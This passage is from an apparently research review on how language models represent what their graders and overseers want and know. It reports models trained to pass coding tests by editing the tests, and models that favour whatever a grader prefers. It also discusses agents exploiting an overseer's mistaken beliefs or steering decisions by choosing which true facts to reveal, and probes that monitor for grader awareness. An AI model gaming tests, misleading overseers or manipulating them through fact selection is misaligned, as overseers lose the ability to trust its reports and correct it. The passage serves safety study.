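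Training a model to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python problems, Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often a model used a coding construct when the grader preferred it than when the opposing party did. This difference averaged 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in Redwood's version. In another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

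These results are strong but have some limits. The evidence about how the tendency develops comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small effect in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

The experiments show that changing what a model believes about a grader's goals can change the model's behaviour, but they don't show that the model combines those goals with the grader's beliefs as separate inputs. The documents changed only what the grader preferred, not what the grader could see or knew. A model that had learned only the rule "do what scores well here" could produce the same results.

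### Changing what the overseer knows

A search found no experiment that changes what a model believes its overseer *knows* while keeping the overseer's preferences fixed. A few come close.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, added a description of a flawed evaluator to each training example, then told the trained model that it had a better evaluator. In one experiment, a model checked simple sums and earned rewards for agreeing with a suggestible user. When told that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs.

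In a second experiment, the training data were politically slanted, and describing an unbiased evaluator raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82% before the slanted training, so the method recovered only part of the loss. Harris and colleagues present their work as a possible way to draw out latent knowledge. The method resembles replacing beliefs, because the model had to act for an evaluator better than any in its training. But a political slant is a preference, and the suggestible evaluator simply rewarded agreement, so neither experiment isolates the evaluator's knowledge.

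*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) comes closer to varying what an overseer will find out, by including hints that someone would check a statement. It reports that these hints had no consistent effect on whether models misreported information. The models may not have taken the hints into account, or their responses may have cancelled out on average.

Other researchers changed what the overseer knew rather than what the model believed the overseer knew. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an expert model criticised the work of smaller models, which then learned from the criticism. Withholding task information such as the reference solution from the expert lowered the smaller models' success by 7.5% on average. The smaller models could benefit from better-informed feedback without representing what the expert knew. Lang and Forré also describe studies in which systems learned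 the wrong behaviour because an evaluator could not see an important fact. In another study they describe, models led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' work.

People's beliefs about an AI system affect their feedback too, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) show in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgements of their behaviour.) Suppose a system can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that will either win 10 or lose 10. A person who thinks the system is skilled will prefer the risky action. If the system would lose more than half the time, the safe action is better, and the person's feedback will teach the system the wrong choice. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by changing the raters' beliefs about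 the system's abilities.

Under idealised assumptions, if a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in value, where γ is the weight it gives to each future step compared with the one before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10. This limit gets weaker as the system looks further ahead, because it can repeat a single bad choice many times.

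### Helping an overseer or exploiting their mistakes

An agent can use an accurate model of an overseer's goals and beliefs for quite different aims. Suppose the agent has two code changes ready and can submit only one. The table uses the values of the manager who minds broken code.

| | Manager's confidence | What approval seems to be worth | Agent's estimate | What approval is worth on that estimate |
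|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound change with few tests | 85% | +4 | 90% | +6 |
| Change with a missing test | 95% | +8 | 20% | −22 |

An agent that aims for the strongest approval will submit the change with the missing test, while one that aims for informed approval will submit the sound change. Both use the same model of the manager and differ only in whether they choose using the manager's beliefs or their own. The more changes an agent can choose from, the more likely it is that the manager overrates the one that would get the strongest approval.

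Researchers who study deception already use models of this kind. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) represents a listener's beliefs and rewards separately, updates the beliefs after each message, and assumes the listener then does whatever seems best to them. This helps measure how far a speaker misleads a listener, but a speaker could also use the same calculation to choose a misleading message.

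AI systems without such models are not necessarily safer. The robot hand very probably had no representation of what its evaluators believed, but it still learned behaviour that fooled them because that behaviour earned rewards. A lumped model trained on approvals could learn to remove tests in the same way. Separable inputs add the ability to foresee mistakes that never came up in training. This ability makes deliberate exploitation more flexible, but an agent also needs it to notice that a user has mixed up two files or that a manager is about to approve something they would regret.

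One cautious use of the model is to decide what to tell the manager. If actual and informed approval differ, the manager is missing something important, and the agent should mention the missing test before asking for a decision. The manager then decides, so the agent doesn't have to act on its guess about what an informed manager would want. If the agent has misjudged the manager's goals, the result is usually just an unnecessary sentence in a report.

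This is harder when there are hundreds of facts and the manager has time for five. The agent then has to choose which to present, and its choice can steer the decision even if every statement is true. The persuaders in Moore and colleagues' game could not lie, and won by choosing which facts to reveal. An agent informs the manager if it uses its model of the manager to pick facts that would change the manager's mind in either direction, but manipulates the manager if it uses that model to pick only facts that favour approval.

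Separable inputs could also help people monitor an AI system. If researchers could read what a model represents as true and what it represents its overseer as believing, they could look for cases where the two differ and the model goes ahead without saying so. Some of the tools for this may already exist. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could tell which tasks had rewards that were easier to exploit, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. A monitor that detects only awareness of a grader would also flag a model that was working out its overseer's misunderstanding in order to explain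 it, so the monitor would also have to check what the model then told the overseer.
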